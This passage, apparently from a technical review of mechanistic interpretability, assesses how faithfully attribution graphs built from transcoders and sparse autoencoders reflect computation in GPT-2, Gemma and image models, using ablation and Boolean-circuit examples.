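In a stricter test, Ameisen and colleagues made the same perturbation in the original model and the local replacement model, then compared the entire resulting changes in activation. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. At a cosine similarity of 0.8, even a perfectly scaled prediction would have an error of 0.36, so most of the error came from the direction of the predicted change.

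The agreement got worse over further layers, more so for the size of the response than for its direction. Larger transcoders had slightly worse directions and much worse sizes. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the sizes diverge because the replacement model lacks the original's normalization, which would rescale the residual stream after a change. Their graphs are most reliable for effects within a few layers of the perturbed feature, but the path from a word in the prompt to the answer may be much longer.

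### Testing with open-source tools

*circuit-tracer*, a library by Hanna and colleagues, lets users run these experiments on open models. It supports models with up to 14 billion parameters, whereas earlier open-source tools for feature circuits stopped at 2 billion. Users can draw a graph from a single prompt and then set any feature to a new value. The library works with both per-layer and cross-layer transcoders.

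The library's default intervention is iterative patching, which recomputes the transcoder's features inside the chosen range so that they respond to the change. Ameisen and colleagues consider this less suitable for validating a graph, because errors can build up as the features are repeatedly recomputed. The transcoder, not the original MLPs, also determines the response inside the range, so if the range covers most of the model, the experiment comes close to testing the replacement against itself. Constrained patching, which the library also offers, is the better choice for checking a graph.

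### An ablation test on an image model

Mazur and colleagues tested graphs in FLUX.1[schnell], which turns random noise into a picture in four steps. The model processes the text prompt and the image in separate streams that interact through attention. The researchers trained a transcoder for each stream in the first 16 layers and drew graphs, each explaining how one feature became active at one step.

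They tested 86 graphs. From each, they took the 30 most influential features, ablated them one at a time in the original model, and measured the change in the input to each of the other 29, which gave 870 pairs per graph. Unlike in Anthropic's tests, the attention weights and all later MLPs could change in response to the ablation. The table also shows how much of the target feature's input came from features and errors in the pruned graphs.

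| | Graphs for image features (51) | Graphs for text features (35) |
|---|---|---|
| Input from features | 46% | 84% |
| Input from errors | 30% | 3.5% |
| Mean rank correlation | 0.676 | 0.545 |
| Lowest and highest rank correlation | 0.346 and 0.895 | 0.323 and 0.730 |
| Mean linear correlation | 0.769 | 0.744 |

The image result is close to the 0.72 for language models, even though attention could change. But the worst image graph had a correlation of 0.346, so a good average doesn't guarantee that a particular graph is accurate.

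The text graphs explained nearly twice as much of their targets' input as the image graphs did, yet they were worse at ranking the effects of ablations. A graph can therefore account for most of a feature's input and still poorly predict the effects of ablations in the original model. Both kinds of graph predicted the strongest influences fairly well. Among weaker influences, pairs with about the same predicted influence could have effects that differed by a factor of ten or more.

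On 30 targets, increasing the number of backward passes from 500 to 1,500 doubled the size of the pruned graphs but raised the rank correlation only from 0.658 to 0.691, so missing nodes are unlikely to be the main source of the disagreement. Mazur and colleagues note that the 86 targets came from their case studies and are not an independent sample, although they did not select the pairs within each graph by hand.

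They also tested whether a graph is better than simpler methods for finding useful features. FLUX tends to paint some objects in their usual colour whatever the prompt requests, such as a red stop sign when the prompt asks for a white one. They suppressed a feature for red together with three others, chosen either from its graph or because they were often active alongside it. On 240 images per method, suppressing the features chosen from the graph produced the requested colour in 82.1 per cent of images, against 76.7 per cent for the co-active features, a difference that was not statistically significant. Suppressing the features from the graph destroyed the object less often, in 13.8 per cent of images against 21.7 per cent.

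The graph had a larger advantage on two other image models, where a vision-language model judged the pictures instead of a person. On FLUX.1[dev], features chosen using the graph corrected 81.9 per cent of the images that originally had the wrong colour, compared with 62.7 per cent for co-active features. On SD3.5-medium, the figures were 65.7 and 41.4 per cent.

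## Whether the graph shows the model's own intermediate steps

A transcoder can match an MLP's output while using different intermediate steps from the model's. The attribution graph then precisely describes a mechanism the model doesn't use. Ablating features often fails to reveal this, because a graph that omits a step can still connect the right inputs to the right outputs.

### A two-step circuit drawn as one step

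*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a model whose weights the researchers set by hand. The model takes four inputs, each +1 or −1, and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), which is true only if a differs from b and c differs from d. It has two MLP layers and no attention. Layer 0 has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

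g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

Layer 1 has one neuron, which reads those four:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a is 1 and b is −1, then e is 1. If a and b are equal, e and f are both 0. The sum e + f + g + h reaches 2 only when both XORs are true, so i is 1 in that case and 0 otherwise. Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream, so we know the true circuit, in which the inputs determine e to h, and those determine i.

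The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 features in each layer. With enough sparsity pressure, it reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly using only eight layer-0 features and no layer-1 features. On average, about two of these were active per input. Four of the eight each detect one of the inputs that make the whole expression true, and write the correct values for both layers. The other four each detect that one of the XORs is false and cancel the corresponding outputs.

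An idealized version of one of these features is

ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3)

For the input (1, −1, 1, −1), the terms before the −3 add up to 4, so the feature is 1. For the other 15 inputs they add up to at most 2, so the feature is 0. Three more features with different signs detect the other inputs that make i true, and the four together give i without using e, f, g or h.

A graph drawn from the trained transcoder would show features in layer 0 writing i directly. It would show no influence of e through h on i, although the model has no other route to i. Its replacement and completeness scores would still be perfect.

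### The ablation that exposes the missing step

Removing the layer-1 neuron stops the model from computing i, but that alone doesn't show the graph is wrong. Cross-layer transcoders are meant to merge features that several layers build up together (cross-layer superposition), and removing one layer's share of such a feature would also reduce it. The more informative test cuts the connection between the layers, so that layer 1 no longer receives layer 0's output.

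Suppose two layers each read x from the residual stream and add it to the same output direction. When x is 1, the output is 2 with or without the connection between the layers, so merging them into one feature loses nothing. In the Boolean model, cutting the connection makes i equal to ReLU(0 − 1), or 0, for every input, and the model stopped working when the researchers made this cut.

Ablating the transcoder's feature would not have revealed the mistake. The table compares the graph's predictions with the model's behavior on the input (1, −1, 1, −1), where the idealized feature writes 1 to each of e, g and i.

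| Intervention | i predicted by the graph | i in the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Remove everything the feature writes | 0 | 0 |
| Remove only what it writes at layer 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Change a to −1 but hold e and g at 1 | 0 | 1 |

The usual experiment removes the whole feature, and it confirms the graph. The prediction fails only when the intervention separates the feature's effect on the intermediate values from its effect on the output. Ameisen and colleagues' constrained patching changes all of a feature's outputs within a range of layers, so it would also confirm this graph.

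### Why training favours the shortcut

The sparsity penalty favors a lookup table over the model's own circuit. Averaged over the 16 inputs, the circuit has 1.25 active neurons, one in layer 0 and 0.25 in layer 1. A lookup table with one feature for each of the 12 inputs that make at least one XOR true would average only 0.75 active features, and it would fit in a transcoder with 32 features per layer. The trained transcoder learned neither solution and used about two active features, possibly because rescaling the targets gave inactive neurons nonzero targets.

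In a larger model, a transcoder can stay sparser by reusing features that are already active. A TopK transcoder limits the number of active features, and a feature counts once whether it writes to one layer or ten. Other sparsity penalties also depend on the length of the vectors a feature writes, measured after concatenating them across layers. Four vectors of length 1 have a concatenated length of √4 = 2, so a feature that writes all four incurs a penalty of 2, while four separate features that write one each incur a total of 4. For N layers, the penalties are √N and N.

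The sparsity penalty depends on how many features are active, not on how many the transcoder has, so it does not rule out this shortcut even though flattening a deep computation usually takes many more units. With ten XORs instead of two, the two-step circuit needs 21 neurons, while a lookup table needs 1,024 features for the true inputs alone, but only one of those features would be active at a time. In such a case, the transcoder's limited size prevents the shortcut. A transcoder that can't store every combination would probably store the common ones, so graphs may be most likely to skip steps on familiar text.

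The study proposes measuring each layer's vector separately, which would raise the penalty in the example from 2 to 4. One researcher who tried something similar on Qwen 3 models reported informally that it barely changed how the active features were spread over the layers. This may be partly because the penalty in that experiment applied a tanh function to the length. Tanh levels off at 1, so once a feature is clearly active, extra length adds almost nothing to the penalty, however one measures it.

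Another proposal is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. In an 80-layer model, a limit of five layers would also reduce the number of output matrices from 3,240 to about 400. The graph could still omit steps within those five layers, but it couldn't skip from the first layer to the last. The researchers had not tested these remedies systematically.

### Signs of the bias in language models

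No large language model has a known circuit to compare with a graph, so the evidence for these models is indirect. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes its evidence as preliminary. The researchers trained cross-layer and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2-small with 10,000 features per layer and an average of about 12 to 15 active. In the cross-layer transcoder, layer 0 often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. The per-layer transcoders had similar numbers of active features in every layer, even though the researchers trained them jointly on the summed loss to make the comparison fair. This rules out the explanation that GPT-2's first layer simply needs more features.

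The pattern looks different in a larger model. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a cross-layer transcoder for Qwen3-8B a budget of 360 active features per token and let training divide them among 36 layers. The middle layers, which are the hardest to reconstruct, received the most features, peaking at 14.4 per token in layer 16. A JumpReLU version, closer to the kind of transcoder used on GPT-2, peaked in the same layer.

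The early layers still received more active features than their difficulty would suggest, with 13.8 in layer 3, while the last layer received only 0.9. Zhuo and colleagues attribute the early surplus to the low penalty for writing to later layers, and say that features from earlier layers partly reconstruct the last layers. Their result supports the proposed incentive, but it also shows that features don't have to pile up in the first layer. Their transcoder had better replacement and completeness scores than the alternatives they trained, but those scores can't be used to detect skipped steps.

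The study of unfaithful circuits used public transcoders to build attribution graphs for Gemma-2-2B, then added up the positive edges from the features in each layer. With the per-layer transcoders, the total grew roughly in proportion to depth. With the cross-layer transcoder, nearly all of it came from layers 0 and 1. The study reports the number of prompts as both 60 and 45, but the discrepancy hardly matters for a contrast this large.

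It is less clear how to interpret the contrast. The two sets of transcoders came from different groups, so they differ in more than how many layers a feature can write to. A faithful graph would also show some concentration, because when one feature represents a concept that many layers amplify, the graph counts all of that feature's output towards the layer where it starts.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) measures how much of each feature's output goes to later layers in two public cross-layer transcoders, one for Gemma 2 2B and one for Llama 3.2 1B. The score is the sum of the squared lengths of the vectors a feature writes to later layers, divided by the same sum over all layers it writes to. A feature that writes a vector of length 2 to its own layer and vectors of length 1 to four later layers would score 4 / (4 + 4) = 0.5.

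Shabalin and Piotrowski then checked how closely the direction each feature detects matches that of a neuron in the same layer. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93 depending on the model and layer. They take this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. However, a feature that several layers compute together might not match a neuron in any one of them, so a transcoder working as intended could also produce this correlation.

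### How the model completes the MIT licence

The study's one detailed case uses text that Gemma-2-2B has memorized. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" in the MIT software licence, the model predicts the next word, "sell", with near certainty.

The graph from per-layer transcoders has two groups of late features that combine to produce the output. One promotes forms of "sell", including "sold" and "selling". The other is active on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs. On this account, the model uses its general knowledge of grammar and adds a small correction for the memorized word. The cross-layer graph also has a feature that promotes "sell", but no counterpart to the verb-list features. Its late features connect mainly to features in layers 0 and 1 that respond to particular tokens or are active on almost everything. A reader would conclude from this graph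 that the model looks the answer up.

The researchers tested whether the verb-list features do what their label suggests. The features were active at the expected position in 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of present-tense verbs, and in none of 20 controls. Setting them to −0.7 times their normal value changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling". On an invented licence, the same change shifted the predictions towards words such as "publishing" and "printing".

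This is fairly good evidence that the model represents something like verb tense at that point and that this representation affects the next word, including in text the model can't have memorized. It is weaker evidence about how the model normally arrives at that word, since steering shows the effect of changing a direction but doesn't show where the direction's value came from. The features also missed nine of the 20 lists, so their label may be too broad. The researchers acknowledge that the model might use a shallow lookup for the licence, in which case the cross-layer graph would be correct and the per-layer graph would contain steps the model doesn't take.

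### A transcoder that memorizes what the model does not

A transcoder can learn a different mechanism even when there are no layers to skip. Olah trained one on a single layer that computes the absolute value of each coordinate:

yⱼ = |xⱼ| = ReLU(xⱼ) + ReLU(−xⱼ)

The natural solution has two features per coordinate, one for positive values and one for negative. The transcoder learned almost exactly those features from training inputs that each had random values between −1 and 1 in some coordinates and zeros in the rest.

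Olah then repeated one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), throughout the training data. When p made up 5 per cent of the data, the transcoder learned a feature that activates on p and outputs p, which Olah calls a datapoint feature. The features for the first three coordinates also shifted and no longer activated on p. The transcoder had memorized p, even though the original layer does not treat p differently from other inputs.

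An example of such a feature is

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2)

with an output direction of (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). At p it equals 1 and gives exactly the right output, using one active feature where the natural solution needs three. But suppose x₁ falls to 0.9. The real layer gives 0.9, 1 and 1 for the first three outputs. If no other feature becomes active, the transcoder gives 0.9 for all three. A graph for p would therefore show each of the three inputs influencing all three outputs, when each really influences only its own.

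Datapoint features form only when training data is repeated and there is pressure to keep few features active. When Olah varied the repetition and the pressure, the amount of memorization depended on their product. Licences and other standard texts are repeated often, so datapoint features could also form in transcoders for language models. This possibility complicates the MIT case, because a memorized feature in the graph could come from the model, the transcoder or both.

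Olah also tested a remedy called Jacobian matching. The Jacobian is the table of slopes of every output with respect to every input. For the first three coordinates at p, the layer's Jacobian and the example transcoder's are

| | Layer | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| y₁ with respect to x₁, x₂, x₃ | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| y₂ with respect to x₁, x₂, x₃ | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| y₃ with respect to x₁, x₂, x₃ | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

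The outputs at p are identical, but the Jacobians differ in six entries. Jacobian matching adds the sum of the squared differences, here 6, to the training loss. Computing every entry would take too much compute in a large model, so Olah multiplies both Jacobians by a random vector v and penalizes the squared difference between the results. If the coordinates of v are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, this penalty also averages 6.

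With this penalty, the datapoint feature disappeared, although the features for the first three coordinates remained slightly distorted. Olah asks readers to place low confidence in all the claims in this informal note. The note also describes how a transcoder can cheat by adding barely active features with large weights, which change the slopes but add little to the sparsity penalty. A sparsity penalty closer to a plain count of active features reduces this problem.

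A perfect match may not be desirable. If the model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, the Jacobian will contain traces of those other features. A transcoder that copied these traces would be harder to understand without being more informative.

Olah tested the method on a single layer, but it would also detect the shortcut in the Boolean model. When both XORs are true, the slope of i with respect to e or g is 1 in the model, but 0 in the cross-layer transcoder because nothing is active in its layer 1. However, matching the slopes in every layer would penalize a transcoder for merging layers that really build the same feature together.

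### Should faithfulness mean correct predictions?

One critic of the Boolean example argued that faithfulness is about new inputs, and that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on them. The critic suggested running the transcoder on inputs other than +1 and −1 and looking for different outputs. The researchers welcomed the test but rejected the definition. Two models could multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school, but a description of how one works would still be false of the other.

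The definitions lead to different answers in the Boolean example. The four idealized features produce the same i as the model for every input between −1 and 1, including fractions, so they would pass the proposed test inside that range. They fail outside it. For example, when a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 1, the model has e = 2 and i = 1, but all four features are 0. The trained transcoder has different weights and might fail on less extreme inputs.

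Much of the disagreement goes away if the predictions include the effects of changing internal values. The shortcut can be right about every ordinary input and still be wrong about what happens to i when someone changes e. That may be acceptable to a user who only wants to forecast the output. A causal explanation of a forward pass also has to be right about the effects of such changes, because it is a claim that particular internal values produced later ones.

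Another reader asked whether it matters that the transcoder found a single-layer solution, since a single layer can compute the Boolean function. The researchers replied that a transcoder is meant to reveal how this model solved the task, and this model used two steps. Someone who wants to know whether a model calculates or recalls the answer to an arithmetic problem will reach the wrong conclusion if the tool represents calculation as recall.

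The same reader found the licence example unconvincing because it might show only that one transcoder missed one middle-layer feature. The researchers answered that the sparsity penalty encourages transcoders to miss such features, and that they were working on more cases. The penalty explains why the error could be common, and the results from GPT-2 and Gemma are what one would expect if it were. But none of this evidence measures how often a graph omits a step that the model takes. Cutting the connection between layers for a sample of edges in many graphs would give that rate without requiring a known circuit.

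### Do per-layer transcoders avoid the problem?

A per-layer transcoder can't use a layer-0 feature to write the output of layer 1 directly. Olah argues that this limits how far the transcoder's mechanism can drift from the model's, because each transcoder has only one nonlinear step to predict the layer's true output. Olah compares this to two sorting programs that must have the same contents in memory after every operation, and so are probably the same program.

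In the Boolean model, the per-layer transcoder did learn the true circuit: its layer-1 features read only e, f, g and h. But it could have learned a different one, because the inputs a to d are still in the residual stream at layer 1. Four layer-1 features of the form ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) would have reproduced i just as well, and the sparsity penalty would be no higher because only one of them would be active at a time. The cross-layer transcoder also matched the output of every layer, so matching the intermediate values doesn't guarantee the same steps between them.

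Measurements on a real model are also mixed. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the Jacobian of a per-layer transcoder with that of the MLP it approximates, at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, and found a cosine similarity of about 0.3, where 1 means identical up to scale. Nearly all the agreement came from "neuron features", whose detecting and output directions both closely match those of a single neuron in the MLP. The remaining features had a similarity of only about 0.05. In late layers, keeping only the MLP's most active neurons matched its Jacobian at least as well as the whole transcoder did.

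Some of the shortfall may be harmless, for the reason Olah gives for not wanting a perfect match. Shabalin and Piotrowski also measured only slopes for this comparison, not how the features respond to interventions. In a separate test on addition in Llama-3.1-8B, ablating 87 transcoder features reduced accuracy from 94.3 to 30.6 per cent, close to the 23.6 per cent left after zeroing the 28 neurons known to perform the task. Most of the 87 features matched one of those neurons. An attribution graph is therefore more likely to show the model's own steps where its nodes are neuron features. Neuron features account for over half of all feature activations in late layers but are much rarer in early ones.

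### What carries over to graphs of SAE features

The model's own attention blocks and MLPs still run between one SAE and the next. An SAE graph like those of Marks and colleagues takes its gradients from those layers, so it can't skip a step the way a cross-layer transcoder can.

In the Boolean model, suppose an SAE on the residual stream after layer 0 has one feature for each of e to h. On the input (1, −1, 1, −1), the slopes of i with respect to e and g are both 1. When the intermediate nodes are held constant, as in Marks and colleagues' edge formula, the slope of i with respect to a is 0. The graph therefore correctly has edges from e and g to i and none directly from a. If the SAE had no feature for e, the influence of e would pass through the SAE error. That step would then be unlabelled, but the graph would not have a false edge bypassing it.

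The sparsity penalty can still affect what the nodes represent. An SAE might use a single feature for "e and g are both 1", because that takes one active feature instead of two. The graph would then keep both layers but merge the two XORs into one node. An SAE could also learn a feature for a frequently repeated input, like Olah's datapoint feature. Olah considers such choices more forgivable in an SAE, since any set of understandable features that reproduces an activation is a valid description of its contents. But these choices can make the computation harder to follow, and an edge from a merged feature doesn't show what either part does alone.

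There is some evidence that SAE features are further from a model's own units than transcoder features are. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer language model on children's stories, with only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP able to be active at a time. Each MLP's output is therefore a sum of eight known vectors, the kind of structure that SAEs assume. They then trained an SAE and a transcoder on the third MLP, each with 8,192 features and eight active at a time, and compared each neuron's output vector with the closest learned vector.

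The average cosine similarity was 0.465 for the SAE and 0.709 for the transcoder. The transcoder also did better when the number of active features or the selection rule changed. The SAE had the easier task, because it receives the output it has to reconstruct, and a perfect solution was possible. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that an SAE can reconstruct activations well using convenient directions that don't correspond to the units that produced the activations. They also conclude that the transcoder's need to imitate the MLP's response to its input rules out many such solutions.

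The comparison covers one layer of a small model designed to have sparse neurons, and it uses an SAE on an MLP's output. The residual stream SAEs in a feature graph instead have to represent the combined output of many layers, which may have no single correct set of units.

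## Whether the graph explains the prediction: a case in GPT-2-small

Researchers draw feature graphs for people to read, but people can read an accurate graph and still not understand why the model predicted a word. Readability therefore needs its own test. Udell came close to running one in two studies of GPT-2-small. In the first, from July 2024, Udell measured edges by ablation, and in the second, from a year later, estimated them from gradients. Both studies use the prompt "Copyright (C", after which the model gives ")" a probability of 82 per cent.

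### Ablating every feature on one prompt

For *Causal Graphs of GPT-2-Small's Residual Stream*, Udell placed an SAE on the residual stream at every layer. He zeroed one feature at a time, at every position in the prompt, and used the resulting change in each next-layer feature as the edge between the two. He subtracted only the zeroed feature's contribution from the activation, which left the SAE error in place. He then kept the largest edges that formed paths.

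The four remaining graphs consisted mainly of chains. A feature in one layer had its strongest effects on features with much the same meaning in the next layer, and this pattern continued through much of the model. One chain concerned being inside parentheses, one concerned acronyms, and two concerned words that begin with C. Udell compares the residual stream to a working memory that holds the model's current hypotheses about the next token.

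None of the chains reached back to the token embeddings. Udell suspects that attention layers write the features into the residual stream at the final position. The graphs therefore show that information persists from layer to layer, but not how the model derived it from the prompt.

He also compared the effect of an ablation with that of a milder change. He multiplied one layer-3 feature by a range of factors and recorded the response of one layer-4 feature. The response was almost a straight line with a single jump, so a gradient would predict most changes to that edge well. But he tested only one pair of features, which is little evidence about the thousands of others.

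### Removing a whole chain

To test whether the chains do what their labels suggest, Udell zeroed all the features of a chain together in a new prompt. For the parenthesis chain, he used "In a Lisp dialect, every expression begins with ( and ends with". GPT-2-small gives ")" a probability of 42.2 per cent after this prompt. The ablation reduced that to about zero and raised the probability of "(" by 32.6 percentage points. As a control, he zeroed feature 0 in each of the same layers, which lowered the probability of ")" by only 3 points.

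| Chain | End of the test prompt | Most likely token | Change without the chain | Change without the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parentheses | "begins with ( and ends with" | ")", 42.2% | −42.2 points | −3.0 points |
| Acronyms | "Foreign Direct Investment (F" | "DI", 99.9% | −80.7 points | −1.5 points |
| C-words, first chain | "a new report from C" | "NET", 14.9% | −14.9 points | −14.8 points |
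| C-words, second chain | "a new report from C" | "NET", 14.9% | −14.9 points | −14.9 points |

Removing the parenthesis and acronym chains had far more effect than removing their controls. For the C-words, removing the controls eliminated "NET" just as thoroughly as removing the chains did, so the tokens that replaced it are more informative. Without the first C-word chain, the model mostly predicted a full stop, a comma or a new word, as if "C" were already complete. Without the control features, it still continued the word, with tokens such as "Q" or "ough". It also continued the word without the second chain, with "ri" or "uy", so this test gives little reason to think the second chain has a special role in completing C-words.

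Using feature number 0 also makes the control weak. Since most SAE features are inactive at any given position, the 3-point fall may only mean that the control features were barely active in the Lisp prompt. A stricter control would have used features with coefficients about as large as those in the chain.

Like the faithfulness test, this experiment evaluates the features as a group and not the arrows between them.

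### Two tests that failed

Udell also tried the opposite experiment, zeroing every feature except those in a graph, and this ruined the model's output. He concluded that the strongest version of his hypothesis, that the graph is the whole circuit, must be false.

That conclusion is right, but the test was harsher than Marks and colleagues' faithfulness test. They replaced removed features with their mean values and left the first two layers intact, while Udell set everything outside his graph to zero. His chains also begin after the embeddings, so he probably removed the features that represent the "(" in the prompt. Without them, attention would have had little from which to compute the start of the parenthesis chain. The ruined output shows that the graph is far from sufficient, but it doesn't show that any of its edges are wrong.

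In the other failed test, Udell ablated the chains on hundreds of snippets of ordinary web text and averaged the changes in the output. He had hoped to see no effect where a chain was irrelevant, but the changes looked like random noise. One reader suggested that SAE features overlap so much that almost everything depends slightly on almost everything else. Udell partly withdrew this result in his second study, saying that he hadn't run the test at a suitable scale and that the effects become clean with more text.

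### The same prompt with gradient edges

The second study replaced the ablations with a version of Marks and colleagues' algorithm that used the loss as its output measure. Udell first ran it on "Copyright (C" with the old residual-stream SAEs. It recovered at least one of the earlier chains, about C-words, as its strongest result. He found the graph hard to read but took the recovered chain as a sign that the method worked.

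He then added SAEs for the attention and MLP outputs and examined five prompts. For each prompt, he took the last-layer feature with the largest score and labelled it with the tokens it promoted most in that forward pass. Because he found these tokens by intervening on the feature, the labels describe its effect on that prompt.

| Prompt | Most likely token | Label of the top feature |
|---|---|---|
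| Copyright (C | ")", 82% | Closing parentheses and forms of "be" |
| The biggest name in basketball is Michael | "Jordan", 81% | Various last names for a Michael |
| Make America Great | "Again", 95% | Capitalized transition words |
| To be or not to be, that is the | "question", 6% | "Question" |
| Good morning starshine, the Earth says | "hello", 9% | Code |

Udell counts two successes, the features for closing parentheses and "question". For each, he also looked at the strongest incoming edge from each of the three preceding sublayers. Two of the three features that led to the parenthesis feature had no clear meaning, and the third was for casual exclamations. The results for "question" were similar, and two of its three features had already appeared for the parenthesis. He concluded that the edges did not show him why the model made its predictions.

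### Does an unclear last feature undermine the whole graph?

Udell argues that every node and edge in an explanatory graph should add to the explanation as one traces back from the output. If the last features don't explain the prediction, he says, nothing earlier in the graph can, because earlier features affect the output only through later ones.

The causal part of this argument holds for all the last-layer nodes together, including the SAE error, but Udell examined one feature per prompt. Suppose a feature for code raises the logit of "hello" by 2, and five features for greetings raise it by 1 each. The code feature has the largest score, but the greeting features account for 5 of the 7 units of increase. Someone who looked only at the top feature would dismiss a graph that explains most of the prediction. Udell doesn't report what share of the effect his top features accounted for.

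A cause can explain part of an outcome when a later step is unclear. Pressing a switch helps explain why a lamp lit, even if nobody has labelled the relay between them. Likewise, a graph might show that a feature for Shakespeare quotations led GPT-2-small to predict "question" through a feature that nobody understands. That would be a useful partial explanation, and a researcher could test it by ablating the quotation feature.

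But Udell was hoping for something like pseudocode, in which a reader can follow each step of the computation, and an unclear step defeats that aim. His result for the parenthesis and "question" prompts is also stronger than the argument about last features, because both graphs had a sensible last feature and were still unclear one step earlier. However, this result rests on six edges from only four different features.

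### Labels that miss what a feature does

Whether a top feature explains a prediction also depends on which other tokens are likely. For "Make America Great", the model gives "Again" 95 per cent and lower-case "again" 3 per cent. The slope of the loss with respect to a wrong token's logit equals that token's probability, so "again" accounts for 60 per cent of the total slope on the wrong tokens. With this loss, a graph mostly explains why the model predicts a capital letter. A feature for capitalized transition words is a reasonable explanation of the capital letter, but it doesn't explain why the slogan ends with this word.

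The feature for various last names is also partly informative, since it narrows the answer to people called Michael. Only the code feature seems unrelated to its prediction. By this looser standard, the method succeeded on four of the five prompts, but it doesn't explain why the model predicted Jordan rather than another Michael's last name.

The code label could be misleading for two reasons. Udell ranked features by the absolute value of their scores, so a top feature may make the correct token less likely. He also labelled features by the tokens they promote, but a feature can make the correct token more likely by suppressing other tokens. Checking the sign of each score would address the first problem, and checking the list of suppressed tokens would address the second.

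### Unclear edges and inaccurate edges

The second study did not measure any edge individually. An edge from a feature for casual exclamations to one for closing parentheses could be a serious estimation error, or it could accurately reflect something the model does for reasons nobody has worked out. Path patching the six edges could have shown which, and would have taken about a dozen more forward passes.

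The two shared features are somewhat suspicious, because it would be odd for the same features to have especially large roles in both closing a parenthesis and completing a line from *Hamlet*. Udell's edge score multiplies a slope by the earlier feature's coefficient, so a feature with a very large coefficient can rank near the top on any prompt. The features that build GPT-2's dominant direction, which Delisle and Tan studied, have such coefficients. Counting how often the two shared features are active in ordinary text would be a quick check.

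The two studies differ in what they looked for as well as in how they calculate edges. The first looked for features that strongly change the next layer's features, which favours information that persists. The second looked for contributions to the loss, which favours whatever distinguishes the correct token from its competitors. Finding readable chains in one study and unclear edges in the other is therefore weak evidence that gradients made the edges unclear, especially since the gradient method recovered a chain when it used the same SAEs.

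### Other reasons for the poor result

Better SAEs might have given clearer graphs. Udell doesn't report how well his SAEs reconstruct GPT-2's activations. Marks and colleagues noticed that circuits from better SAEs had less of their effect in error nodes. But replacing a residual-stream activation in Pythia-70M with the reconstruction from their own SAEs raised the average loss by 0.24 to 0.58, depending on the layer. A rise of 0.5 lowers the probability of the correct token to about 60 per cent of its former value. People could still follow their graphs, so an imperfect SAE doesn't always make a graph unreadable.

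Five prompts are also so few that, even if they were a random sample, two successes would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 5 to 85 per cent. They were not chosen at random, since most are famous phrases that GPT-2 could have memorized. A model might complete a quotation using features specific to that text, whereas it would apply a grammatical rule using features that recur across many prompts and are easier to label.

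Udell also explained individual forward passes, which is harder than explaining a group of them. Marks and colleagues averaged over many similar prompts to study agreement. Averaging favours features with a general role, which are easier to label, but Li and Subramani's results suggest that a readable averaged graph may leave out what Udell was looking for.

### Whether features need to span several layers

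Udell blames his single-layer SAEs. Each approximates the model at one point, and he concludes that such local approximations can't be combined into full explanations. He cites Anthropic's graph of two-digit addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku as proof that features spanning several layers can do better, and suggests that spanning layers is the decisive difference.

That comparison changes too many things at once to support the conclusion. Anthropic's graph came from a much larger model and used millions of transcoder features instead of SAE features. Its edges were linear, and researchers had grouped related features by hand. A fairer comparison would run Udell's five prompts through GPT-2-small with SAEs, per-layer transcoders and cross-layer transcoders of similar size. This is feasible, since Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* trains cross-layer transcoders on the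 same model to see whether they recover a known circuit.

Marks and colleagues' work on Pythia-70M is a counterexample to the stronger form of Udell's claim. One of their graphs, also built from single-layer SAEs, covers texts in which the next word is "to". It has one route for words that "to" can follow directly, as in "They were excited to", and another for objects that come before "to", as in "They asked us to". The two routes reach the output without fully merging. A reader needs the edges to see this, because a list of features wouldn't show which ones work together. In another graph, for number sequences, features that detect a repeated pattern such as "A3 … A" combine with features that increment a number to predict 4.

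These graphs are readable, but Marks and colleagues did not ablate individual edges to confirm the routes. They describe much of their evaluation as qualitative.

Cross-layer features alone don't make a graph easy to read. Birardi and Paulo (2026) report in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* that a cross-layer graph for a short factual prompt in Gemma-2-2B usually contains 600 to 5,000 features and can take an experienced person about two hours to interpret. If a cross-layer graph is easier to follow, that may be because it skips steps the model takes, which would be the wrong reason to prefer it.

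Another way to get readable circuits is to change the model. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) trains transformers in which most weights are zero and shows a complete circuit for closing a string, a task much like closing a parenthesis. So a full account of such behaviour doesn't require cross-layer features. The circuit doesn't explain how GPT-2 does such tasks, since a network trained to be sparse may use a different method. The paper also reports preliminary attempts to connect a sparse model to an ordinary one, layer by layer, so that the sparse model can help explain the ordinary one.

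### Using the features to edit a classifier

A graph may still identify useful features even if nobody can follow it from end to end. In the best-known example, Marks and colleagues edited a classifier of professors and nurses by ablating 55 of the 67 features in its circuit, a method they call SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming). Their main result is the classifier's accuracy on the group it classifies least accurately among male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses.

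| Classifier | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|
| Original | 24.4% |
| 55 neurons ablated, chosen using balanced data | 41.5% |
| 55 features ablated, chosen using balanced data | 62.9% |
| 55 features ablated, chosen by people (SHIFT) | 76.0% |
| SHIFT followed by retraining | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data from the start | 91.9% |

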